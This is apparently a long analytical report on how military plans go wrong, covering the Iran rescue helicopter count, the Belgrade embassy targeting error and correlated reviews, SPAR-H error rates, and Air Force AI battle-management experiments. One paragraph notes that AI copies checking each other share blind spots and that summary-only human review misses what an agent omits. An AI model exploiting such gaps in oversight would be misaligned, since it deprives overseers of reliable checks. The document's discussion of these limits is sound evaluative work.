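The planners chose eight helicopters based on the judgment of experienced pilots and an analysis of 18 months of fleet records, which seemed to show an acceptable risk. The reviewers estimated that a planner unconstrained by secrecy would have asked for at least 10 under the task force's combat rules, 11 in the most likely case, and up to 12 based on peacetime records. The carrier had room for a few more helicopters, crews were available, and Desert One had fuel for at least 10 if the task force accepted a smaller reserve.

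A simple calculation shows why two spares may be too few. Suppose, for illustration, that each helicopter has a 75 percent chance of being usable at Desert One and that failures are independent. The probability that exactly k of n helicopters are usable is then C(n,k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k helicopters from n. With eight helicopters, the chances of having exactly six, seven or eight usable are 31, 27 and 10 percent, so the chance of having at least six is 68 percent. With ten helicopters, it is 92 percent.

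If eight helicopters each have a 75 percent chance of working, six will work on average, which is the number needed, but fewer than six will work almost one time in three. Sam Savage, who writes about errors caused by planning with averages, says the rescue planners made the mistake of relying on the average. The reviewers' account does not support him. They mention no 75 percent figure and describe an analysis of fleet data, which may have been wrong for other reasons.

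The result depends heavily on the reliability figure. If each helicopter has a 90 percent chance of being usable, eight give a 96 percent chance of having the six needed at Desert One, and the planners' choice looks sensible. At 75 percent, the plan's minimum of seven at takeoff would have given only a 44 percent chance of having six there. The reviewers also thought it prudent for at least seven to arrive. At 75 percent reliability, eight helicopters would have had a 37 percent chance of meeting that standard, and eleven an 89 percent chance.

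Independence is a poor assumption for the helicopter failures. All eight crews flew the same route and used the same abort procedures, and all the helicopters still flying met the same dust. In clear air, the crew of helicopter 5 might have been able to manage its electrical fault. If bad conditions affect every helicopter at once, each extra one improves the chance of success by less than the simple calculation suggests. Extra checks on a plan also add less when they can fail together, as they did before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

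Suppose that one night in four is dusty, and that each helicopter has a 45 percent chance of being usable on a dusty night and an 85 percent chance on a clear one. The average is still 75 percent. The table gives the chance of having at least six usable helicopters under each assumption.

| Helicopters sent | Failures independent | One night in four dusty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 69% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
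| 11 | 97% | 84% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% |

With eight helicopters, the two assumptions give almost the same risk of falling short. With twelve, the risk is about 1 percent if failures are independent and 13 percent if dust can affect all the helicopters. The figures in the second column are invented too, but they show why a guide aircraft or a weather check could have helped more than another helicopter.

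Spare helicopters also do not reduce delays. Even if all six helicopters at Desert One had been usable, they would have left so late that, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, the rest of the mission could have been in jeopardy.

### Judging a plan that failed

The rescue plan is one of the most closely examined of its era because the mission failed. On the illustrative figures, eight helicopters would have been enough about two times in three. In those cases the force would have flown on to the hideout, and if the rescue had succeeded, the same planning might never have led to a review group or a list of 23 issues. The same gaps may be common in successful missions that nobody has investigated.

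The mission was reviewed because it failed, so the case cannot supply an error rate. To calculate one, someone would have to check comparable plans, including those that succeeded and those never carried out, against the same list of issues. The six reviewers had no reason to do that. Each wrote down whatever troubled him about this mission, and the group then looked for alternatives that might have improved its chances of success or reduced its risks.

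The rescue shows that experienced officers with months to plan can make some of the same mistakes as a hurried battalion staff, such as relying on an assumption that nobody properly tested or failing to get a fact to the people who needed it. The reviewers could also trace the effects of each fault in more detail than most training-center notes allow.

People also disagree about how bad the planning was. The reviewers called it adequate except for the number of spare helicopters and the provisions for weather. They found no culpable neglect and judged the decision to launch justified. William Odom, an Army officer on the National Security Council staff, argued in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memorandum to the President's national security adviser, that the same evidence justified forced resignations at a very high level. He called the lack of guide aircraft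 inexcusable because C-130s had led the helicopters in the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, which also failed to free anyone. He believed that the reviewers had hedged to avoid assigning blame openly, and he accepted some blame himself for encouraging confidence in the operation.

The critics knew how the mission had ended, and the reviewers themselves raised this as an objection to the criticisms. They wrote that the statistics available beforehand may have made eight helicopters look like the best compromise, and that an investigation after a failure is almost bound to find data showing that eight was too few.

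The objection is weaker against findings that an outsider with access to the task force's files could have made on 23 April 1980, before takeoff. The dust table was in those files, and the blade warning had come up in training. The list of problems needing more work after a January exercise included weather and helicopter reliability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Charles Beckwith, who led the ground rescue force, and other Vietnam veterans had doubted the helicopters' reliability from the start. The decision to do without independent reviewers was deliberate, and Vaught understood its risks at the time.

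Hindsight is a bigger problem for the judgment that the task force should have sent more helicopters. The reviewers believed that the task force could have relaxed secrecy a little and sent a larger force without revealing the mission. But they knew only that secrecy had held with eight helicopters, and nobody can say whether it would have held with eleven.

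## How errors passed every check before the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The officers who approved the strike believed the building was a Yugoslav military procurement office. The target had passed reviews at the CIA, at the headquarters of US forces in Europe and at the Pentagon, whereas the planners of the Iran rescue had given up outside review to keep their plan secret.

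*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) records the explanation that Pickering gave the Chinese government that June as President Clinton's envoy. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the similar account that its director, George Tenet, gave a House committee five weeks later. China rejected the American explanation, and The Independent reported that Chinese state television ran a 15-minute rebuttal. Both accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs, so they cannot settle whether anyone meant to hit the embassy. But they are less likely to be invented because they are specific and embarrassing to the agencies that supplied the details.

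### From a street address to coordinates

In March 1999 CIA officers began considering the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target. They had its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but needed its coordinates for a precision strike. In mid-April an intelligence officer tried to find the building on three maps: two local commercial ones from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997.

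None of the maps marked the directorate, and none showed the embassy in the right place. The 1989 map was made before the embassy moved to New Belgrade, and the 1996 map left the embassy out. The 1997 map put the embassy at its former site in Old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building at its actual location.

The officer turned to intersection and resection, techniques that soldiers use to fix a position on a map from landmarks they can identify. Pickering said the officer adapted them using two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, which all stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti and had addresses the officer knew. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to the boulevard and assumed that each line met it at the building's own street number. The line from a hotel at number 10 on its street, for example, would mark number 10 on the boulevard.

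The method works only if parallel streets use the same numbering system, have odd and even numbers on the same sides, and keep the same sequence even where the street names change. Several of those assumptions were false, and the method pointed to a building about 300 metres from the directorate.

In the terms used for staff plans, this was a wrong move that rested on unstated assumptions. If the officer had noted that the address was estimated from the numbering on other streets, a reviewer could have asked how anyone knew that the numbering matched.

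### Reviews that used the same information

The officers then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and other places that bombers had to avoid. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy gave its old address, some four miles away, which it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book and a 1997 report, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite images showed no flags or seals that would have identified the building as an embassy.

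Pickering said the government had not built the no-hit list, which names buildings that bombers must not attack, independently of the target database. Both contained the embassy's old address, so the list did not work as the separate safeguard it should have been.

The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but no one brought up how it had been located. Tenet told the committee that the mistaken location "took on the mantle of fact", and that the package sent to the military contained no warning about it. The CIA did not normally put together such packages by itself and had no written procedure for doing so.

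At European Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in Europe, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with the entry that a mapping analyst had made in the database. This comparison, which Tenet called circular, could reveal a typing error but could not show that the coordinates belonged to the wrong building.

The Pentagon reviewed the target too. Deputy Secretary of Defense Hamre, who testified alongside Tenet, said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers asked whether a target was legitimate, how destroying it would serve the campaign and what else the bombs might damage, but normally assumed its location was correct. He believed they would have questioned this location if the target folder had described how it was determined. Other national agencies should also have reviewed the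 target, but by mistake nobody outside the Defense Department examined it.

Tenet argued that a correct address for the embassy in the databases would have prevented the mistake. It would probably have saved the embassy, but the method used to locate the target would still have been flawed. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, the same reviewers could have checked an accurate list of embassies and still approved the wrong building. Nobody at any stage had the job of confirming that the directorate was at the location given in the target package.

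Army staffs have similar trouble with information that only some people hold. Fallesen lists failing to verify assumptions and failing to assess the quality of information as common weaknesses in tactical planning. Fallesen also reports that in some research people shared as little as 17 percent of the significant information. Several US officials knew where the Chinese embassy was, but the reviewers never asked them.

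### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong. According to Tenet, the officer learned of the proposed target by chance, outside his usual work. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away.

On Tuesday 4 May he called an officer responsible for the target at the task force headquarters in Naples and explained the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he left for two days of training without managing to pass it on. He did not yet know that the military had put the building on the target list.

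He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the bombers would attack that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. He said the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that it was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. The problem never reached a senior manager who might have stopped the strike.

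Pickering had placed the officer's doubts early in the process, when the officer may have had time to stop the strike through a formal channel, but Tenet placed them very late, with only a few days left. In both accounts, the one check that found the error depended on information from outside the target package and on an officer who happened to hear about the target.

### One mistake in 900 targets

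Hamre told the committee that the campaign had involved more than 9,300 strike sorties against more than 900 targets, and that the embassy was the only case in which the target-development process had identified the wrong building. That is about 0.1 percent of the targets. No comparable rate can be calculated for the Iran rescue, so this figure is useful, but it has several limits.

Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten, the bombs hit the right target but also killed civilians. Human error led to the wrong target in three, and hardware failure explained two. Investigators had not yet found the cause of 14, and the remaining case was the embassy. Adding the three human errors to the embassy gives four in 900, or 0.4 percent. If all 14 unexplained cases also involved wrong targets, the total would be 18, or 2 percent, though some were probably hardware failures.

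Some of the 900 targets were also harder to find than others. Hamre noted that an office building in a city is much harder to locate than a refinery or railway yard, which is easy to recognise in a photograph. The error rate for this kind of mistake might be better calculated from the number of office buildings that analysts had to locate from a street address, but he did not give that number.

The embassy bombing resulted from the only target that the CIA picked in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). One failure in one attempt is a rate of 100 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how the CIA would have done with more targets.

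Like the training-center records, the campaign figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Bombing the wrong empty warehouse may not even prompt a report, because it doesn't cause an international crisis the way bombing an embassy does. The figure also leaves out any mistakes that reviewers caught in other target folders, so it doesn't measure how often analysts made them.

A more recent strike may have involved similar failures. In February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had not yet released its investigation, so there is no official account of how the staff checked that target.

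### How much an extra check adds

Suppose three reviewers check a plan, and each catches 80 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125.

Suppose all three reviewers check the same database, and each misses the 20 percent of errors that the database cannot reveal. Any error that gets past the first reviewer will then get past the other two, so 20 percent get through, 25 times as many as before.

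Real reviews fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the share of errors that a common source hides from every reviewer, and let q be the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. With k reviewers, the share of errors that gets past all of them is c + (1 − c) × q^k. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of errors and half of those misses come from the common source, then c is 10 percent and q is one in nine. The table compares the three cases.

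| Number of reviewers | Misses independent | Half the misses from a common source | All misses from a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle case, going from three reviewers to five barely helps, because more reviewers can't bring the figure below the 10 percent that their common source hides. One reviewer with a separate source would help more. In Belgrade, that could have been anyone who had visited the embassy.

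The same applies to AI agents. Developers sometimes have a second copy of a model check the first copy's work. If both copies read the same order and map data and have the same habits from training, they will probably miss many of the same errors. Even if separate tests showed that each copy catches 80 percent of errors, someone would still have to count how many get past both. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has a similar problem, because the reviewer can't see anything the agent leaves out.

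### How errors build up over seven steps

Unlike extra checks, extra steps make a plan more likely to contain an error. If a plan has n steps, each with the same error probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that it has no errors is (1 − p)^n.

A staff that gets each of the seven steps of the military decision-making process right 95 percent of the time will produce a plan without errors about 70 percent of the time (0.95^7). To do so 90 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 98.5 percent of the time.

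As with truncation rates, the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If it still got each action right 95 percent of the time, a staff would complete all eighteen actions in the longer list for mission analysis without an error 40 percent of the time, before it had started on a course of action. An agent that took fifty actions to write a plan, and got each one right 99 percent of the time, would get all fifty right about 60 percent of the time.

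The formula can also estimate the error rate per step from the observers' finding that over 60 percent of division and corps plans were unsatisfactory. If 40 percent of plans were satisfactory and the seven steps were independent and equally hard, the chance of getting each step right would be the seventh root of 0.4, or 0.877, so the staffs would have failed each step about 12 percent of the time.

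The 12 percent figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is unlikely because a weak staff tends to do many steps badly. The same 60 percent of bad plans could result from an average failure rate per step as high as 60 percent, if the staffs that failed did so at every step. The rate could also be as low as 60 divided by seven, or just under 9 percent, if no staff failed at more than one step.

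An observer may accept a plan with several small errors, so the rate for errors of every size could be higher than an estimate based on satisfactory plans. Staffs also catch some of their own mistakes. If a staff makes an error in a share p of steps and catches a share s of those errors before they spread, the chance that a plan of n steps has no uncaught errors is (1 − p × (1 − s))^n. A staff that makes an error in 10 percent of steps but catches half of those errors performs like one that errs in 5 percent and catches none.

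### Borrowing error rates from nuclear plants

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long needed failure rates for people as well as for pumps and valves. They use a set of methods called human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person will fail at a given task. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the US nuclear regulator set out in a 2005 report.

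The reference page *SPAR-H* gives the method's starting failure rates as 0.01, or one failure in 100 attempts, for diagnosis (understanding a situation and deciding what to do about it) and 0.001 for action (carrying out a known procedure). The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, complexity and experience, and multiplies the starting rate by a number for each, which lowers the rate for good conditions and raises it for bad ones.

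US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance divides the work into five steps. The analyst first classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both. The analyst then rates the conditions, calculates the adjusted probability, accounts for dependence between one failure and the next, and applies a minimum value.

A planning step such as mission analysis looks most like diagnosis. For diagnosis, SPAR-H multiplies the base failure rate of 0.01 by 10 when time is barely adequate and by 2 when stress is high. A staff under both conditions would have a 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2 probability of failing at a step. The table applies the formula to seven such steps.

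| Conditions | Failure rate per step | Clean plans, no errors caught | Clean plans, half the errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 93% | 97% |
| High stress | 2% | 87% | 93% |
| Barely adequate time | 10% | 48% | 70% |
| Both | 20% | 21% | 48% |

In the last row, a staff produces a clean plan about one time in five, or just under half the time if it catches half its errors. The 10 percent for barely adequate time is close to the 12 percent calculated from the observers' figure, but the two don't support each other, because an analyst can find a rating to match almost any figure. Rating stress as high as well would give 20 percent, and rating the time as sufficient would give 1 or 2 percent.

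The share of clean plans also depends on how the analyst classifies the steps. Receiving the mission and writing out an approved order might count as actions, which have a starting rate of 0.001. If they do, and the other five steps stay as diagnosis, the share of clean plans in the worst case rises from 21 to 31 percent with the same multipliers.

The SPAR-H multipliers are less precise than they look. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, wrote that the 2005 report and other then-current SPAR-H documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They traced most of them to an older method for nuclear plants, and nobody derived any of them by counting mistakes in military plans.

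The method also estimates the probability of failing at a whole task. Herberger and Boring, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, warn that its figures may not apply to subtasks. They were writing about nuclear plants, but their warning also applies to a military staff, because mission analysis can count as one task or eighteen. If each of the eighteen actions independently failed 20 percent of the time, a staff would complete mission analysis without an error about 2 percent of the time.

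Having too little time usually puts a staff officer under stress, so multiplying by 10 for time pressure and then by 2 for stress may count part of the same effect twice.

The settings differ as well. A plant operator usually has a written procedure and instruments, and engineers can often say afterwards what the right response was. A battalion staff faces an enemy who is trying to mislead it, and two good staffs may choose different plans. An oil installation is much more like a nuclear plant than a command post is, yet researchers who wanted to use SPAR-H in the petroleum industry first proposed changes to its conditions and multipliers.

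For these reasons, a SPAR-H figure is weak evidence of how often staffs make mistakes. The method is more useful as a list of what to record when observing staffs, including how complex the problem was and whether their checks depended on one another. An analyst who applied the dependence step to the Belgrade target would have had to assume that European Command's database check was very unlikely to catch the error.

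The NRC also has a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which models detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action and coordination between teams. Coordination is a large part of staff work, and several of the failures before the embassy bombing occurred when one organisation passed information to another. IDHEAS-ECA might therefore describe a staff better, but researchers would still have to check its estimates against errors counted in actual plans.

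## The US Air Force DASH experiments: human planners and software on the same problems

The error rates in SPAR-H come from another industry, but in 2025 the US Air Force obtained figures from military work by giving people and software similar problems. After the third experiment that year, it reported that 48 percent of the human planners' plans were workable, compared with 97 percent of those from the best software tool. Commentators already cite these figures to argue for smaller headquarters, but both depend heavily on which planners, problems and tools the Air Force chose.

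### Thirteen decisions in a battle

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The office that runs it also leads the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to link the Air Force and Space Force in one network and eventually connect them with the other services. Each round lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas with the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a unit that experiments with command technology. Programmers from several companies build software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks during an operation, try it and suggest changes.

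The rounds follow a scheme called the Transformational Model. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it divides command into 52 choices in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Thirteen of the choices belong to battle management, and the 2025 rounds covered three of them. A battle manager first decides which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something that has appeared, such as a target to strike or a crew to rescue. The battle manager then chooses an aircraft or weapon, and finally adds whatever it needs, such as tankers, jammers, routes and timings, to complete the course of action.

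A course of action in DASH is narrower than those in the bridge example, which covered a whole battalion's attack and came after the staff had worked out its tasks. A DASH crew receives a problem that someone else has already framed and solves it in minutes. The Air Force's own model also treats planning as separate from battle management, so a DASH score leaves out most of what a staff does.

### "On par" with people

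In April 2025, four companies and one Air Force team wrote software for deciding which actions were possible. According to an official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the office at the time, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

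Cannon did not say whether he meant the number of errors or the error rate. If people give 20 answers and get two wrong, software with the same error rate will get six wrong in 60 answers, and someone has to find those six. If he meant that both made two errors, the software's error rate would be a third of the human rate.

It's also unclear whether the experiment measured the software answering by itself or a crew answering with its help. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the software doubled the number of problems that people could address. But Cannon said the software itself responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone.

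Another weakness is that the crews always worked without the software first, so some of the seven-fold gain could be practice. Garcia's timed battalion sped up within about two weeks with coaching and no software. If half the crews had started with the software, the organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

Six companies and one Air Force team took part in the July round, which tested the choice of weapon. The scenario was a simple air attack, but the available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber systems. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Its accuracy was again "on par" with that of the crews.

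The only accuracy figure from July is for one company. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Col. John Ohlund, by then the office's director, said a single fix would have raised the company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The higher figure is an estimate. Nobody published the human error rate, so "on par" could mean that the human planners and the software both did well or that both did poorly.

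Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 300 solutions are valid, 90 are not, and no crew has time to check all 300. The software ranked its solutions, so the most useful figure would be how often the top-ranked one was valid, but the Air Force has not given that figure.

The speed figures for July also vary with what the speaker counted. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative in the office, said crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software about 120 times faster to finish, or 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund said it was sixteen times faster. Perhaps he included the time people took to read and choose, which would make his figure more useful, but he did not explain it.

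Claude also told reporters that some of the software's plans would not work. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The software left out a relevant fact, the weather, and so proposed an unsound plan. Human staffs make both kinds of mistake. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude called the errors subtle and blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

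His account and the press release can both be true, because people make unworkable plans too. He proposes having a person check that each plan is viable, but that works only if the person knows the weapon. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the July battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. A reviewer like him might catch a bad choice of Air Force missile but miss the same mistake with a Navy one.

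### The 97 and the 48

The September round tested how crews and software built courses of action. The crews were American, Canadian and British, and the software again came from six companies and one Air Force team. Some of the problems were ordinary work for battle managers, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea.

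Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the options from the "best in machine-class" met that standard. Ohlund called the software up to 90 percent faster. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent would leave almost two minutes, so he may have been timing more than the software's own run.

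Ohlund acknowledged the limits of the comparison in a later interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The table lists what he and the article's reporter described.

| | Human crews | Best software tool |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | About 20 pages to read before the test | The same pages, after the company had cleaned and converted them |
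| Background | Mostly training in air operations | No training, but data on every weapon in the briefing |
| Data | Unclassified substitutes for the real figures they normally use | The same substitutes, with no real figures to confuse them with |
| Pressure | One hour, with deliberate stress | Stress had no effect |
| Score | 48 percent of options | 97 percent, the best of several tools |

The "less than a minute" figure leaves out the company's preparation. Its programmers had put all the data into one consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. That work took skilled people an unknown number of hours. In the field, orders and reports arrive in whatever form the sender chose, and the July teams had struggled to combine their data sources. A fairer test would have given the crews the cleaned tables too, in searchable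 form, or given the software the raw pages. According to Ohlund, crews often forgot or misremembered the briefing, so a good reference sheet might have narrowed the gap without any AI.

### What the Air Force did not publish

The Air Force has not said how many people took part in September, how many problems they worked on or how many plans they wrote. If the percentages are plain shares of plans, rounded to the nearest whole number, 97 percent implies at least 29 plans, 28 of them workable, and 48 percent implies at least 21, 10 of them workable.

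If the plans succeed or fail independently, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even with samples this small. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 82 to nearly 100 percent for 28 out of 29, and 26 to 70 percent for 10 out of 21. But a crew that misreads a jammer's range will probably spoil every plan that relies on that range, so plans from only a handful of crews and problems would give much less certainty than their number suggests.

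Picking the best of several tools raises the score partly through luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 29 plans, at least one would probably score above its true rate. Luck cannot explain the whole gap, though. The chance of a top score of 28 of 29 would be below 2.5 percent unless the tools' shared rate were at least 76 percent. The organisers could have settled how much was luck by running the winner again on new problems.

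The other effect is that the weaker tools' results are hidden. If the other six averaged 90 percent, the average for all seven was 91 percent. If they averaged 70 percent, the same score as the company whose software needed a fix in July, the average for all seven was 74 percent. The seven tools would have done no better than people on average only if the other six had averaged about 40 percent.

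The human figure seems to cover all the crews. The human equivalent of the best tool would be the best crew, but nobody has published that crew's score. If there had been seven equally skilled crews with 21 plans each, luck alone would have raised the best crew's score to a little over 60 percent, and real differences in skill would have raised it further. Reporting the best tool's score still makes sense for a buyer, because the Air Force can choose which software to use but cannot put its best crew on every shift.

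The term "viable and tactically valid" could also mean several things. Ohlund said the software took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of aircraft. If judges mainly checked plans against the fuel and range figures in the briefing, software that had loaded those figures would have a large advantage. If they also asked whether an experienced commander would accept the plan, a score of 97 percent would be far more impressive. The substitute data may also have lowered the crews' scores. A battle manager who relied on what a real missile can do might have written a sensible plan that was invalid under the scenario's figures.

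The Air Force also has not said who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who worked for the program may have wanted the tools to do well, and sceptical battle managers may have marked them harshly. The organisers could have reduced both risks by putting all the plans into one format and removing the authors' names.

The share of options that are workable also differs from the share of problems solved, because a commander needs only one plan that works. Suppose a crew writes three options for each problem, as Claude said crews did in July. If each has a 48 percent chance of being workable and they fail independently, at least one will work 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.52³). If the three always succeed or fail together, the figure stays at 48 percent. The crew must also recognise which option works. The gap between people and software in problems solved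 could be much smaller than 49 points, or about the same.

The September test also did little to show whether the companies had corrected the fault Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. Software that ignored cloud when choosing a weapon could still have scored well if the judges did not assess that.

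Ohlund's team also saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that an AI model made up. This is encouraging, but the Air Force did not say how many outputs the team checked. If the team checked only 29, it could plausibly have seen none even if the true rate were as high as about 10 percent.

The first two rounds were designed to compare crews with and without the tools, but for September the Air Force published separate scores for people and for software, and none for the two together. The combined score may be the most useful missing number, because the Air Force says that people will make the final decision. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She was giving an impression of how complete the plans were, so her figure does not contradict the 97 percent score, but it suggests that a "viable" plan could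 still need work.

Building courses of action is one of 13 battle-management decisions. If a system got each decision right 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all 13 right about 67 percent of the time (0.97^13). The same calculation with the human rate of 48 percent gives less than one chance in 10,000. Real crews catch some of their own mistakes, so neither figure is a forecast. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

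### Whether stressed crews are the right people to beat

There is a good case for the crews the Air Force used, because commanders go to war with the people they have, and some of those people will be new, tired and out of their depth. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund wanted people under pressure to decide at once, as battle managers do. He told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, that problems spanning several services are "the reality of the future fight". A battle manager cannot order a space or cyber attack but is expected to prepare the option for a general who can. On this view, 48 percent fairly represents how well people do work they will soon have to do.

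The same argument applied to the newly formed staffs at the training centers. A tool meant to help a crew that has no electronic warfare specialist should be compared with that crew's unaided performance.

One objection to the comparison is that the two sides prepared very differently. The programmers had two weeks to build their tools, and in the earlier rounds they watched battle managers at work and adjusted the software in response to their comments. The crews had 20 pages to read about systems that many of them had never used. Much of the 48 percent may therefore reflect a lack of training, which the Air Force could provide without buying software. Crews in a real headquarters could also consult specialists from the other services. The test also used unfamiliar figures in place of the classified ones that crews know and normally work with.

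I think the case against using these numbers is stronger for most of the claims people want to make with them. The September result is reasonable evidence that well-prepared software can beat an unprepared crew on unfamiliar problems when both must answer within the hour. It is almost no evidence about how a practised crew would do on familiar problems with its usual data. The Air Force could have found out by reporting the airstrike and re-basing problems separately, since battle managers already knew that work. If people scored 80 percent on those and 20 percent on the rest, the overall 48 percent would reflect a gap in training more than a limit on human planners. Whether an agent should have to match an unprepared crew or a practised one depends on the job it would do.

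Later writers have qualified the software's figure more carefully than the human one. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, uses the September result to argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information. It notes that the company had prepared the data and that the sprint lasted only two weeks, but both caveats concern the software. The human figure needs at least as many, because it came from battle managers working outside their usual field, while the article is about the staff officers who plan operations for a headquarters.

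### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes six company teams and one military team whose tools passed results to one another through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Members of the Space Force worked beside the battle managers. About 100 personnel took part, according to *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek* in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, but the article does not give the number who were planning.

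This design could show how errors compound from one tool to the next, but the Air Force has published no error rates for May. Ohlund said in the summer that the analysis was still unfinished and that early trends matched the speed gains of previous rounds.

The one detailed comparison from May came from Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that the tool let it complete five or six. This gain is much smaller than the 400-fold figure from the previous July, as one would expect if people still have to read the options and choose. The team also had a week's practice in between. The battle managers also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps improve the software quickly but does not give an independent score.

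Another DASH round, in July 2026, covered recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the laboratory's software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened. The Air Force must therefore have measurements for each trial. It has released no accuracy figures from them and appears to have published no technical report on any round, so the evidence consists of press releases and officers' remarks to reporters. Outsiders also cannot test the winning tool, because the companies are anonymous.

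The July problems were less clear-cut than the earlier ones. The Shadow Operations Center veterans who wrote them changed the rules of engagement (the limits on when crews may use force) partway through. Ohlund said that the Air Force now wants problems with "no perfect answer", where crews must weigh one risk against another. Such problems are closer to what a battalion staff faces but harder to score, because the judges would have to agree on what makes a plan acceptable before anyone could report a figure like 97 or 48 percent.

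## Staff-college and exercise trials that use human work as the yardstick

In the DASH experiments, judges scored crews and software by the same standard, whether their plans were workable. Other recent trials have used human work as the standard, so a machine scores well if its product resembles what people made. The clearest example comes from the Command and General Staff College, the US Army's school for mid-career officers.

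Thad Weist, who teaches tactics there, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did mission analysis the usual way, with minimal help from AI, and finished with a briefing. A two-student team built AI agents to produce a parallel briefing on the same scenario.

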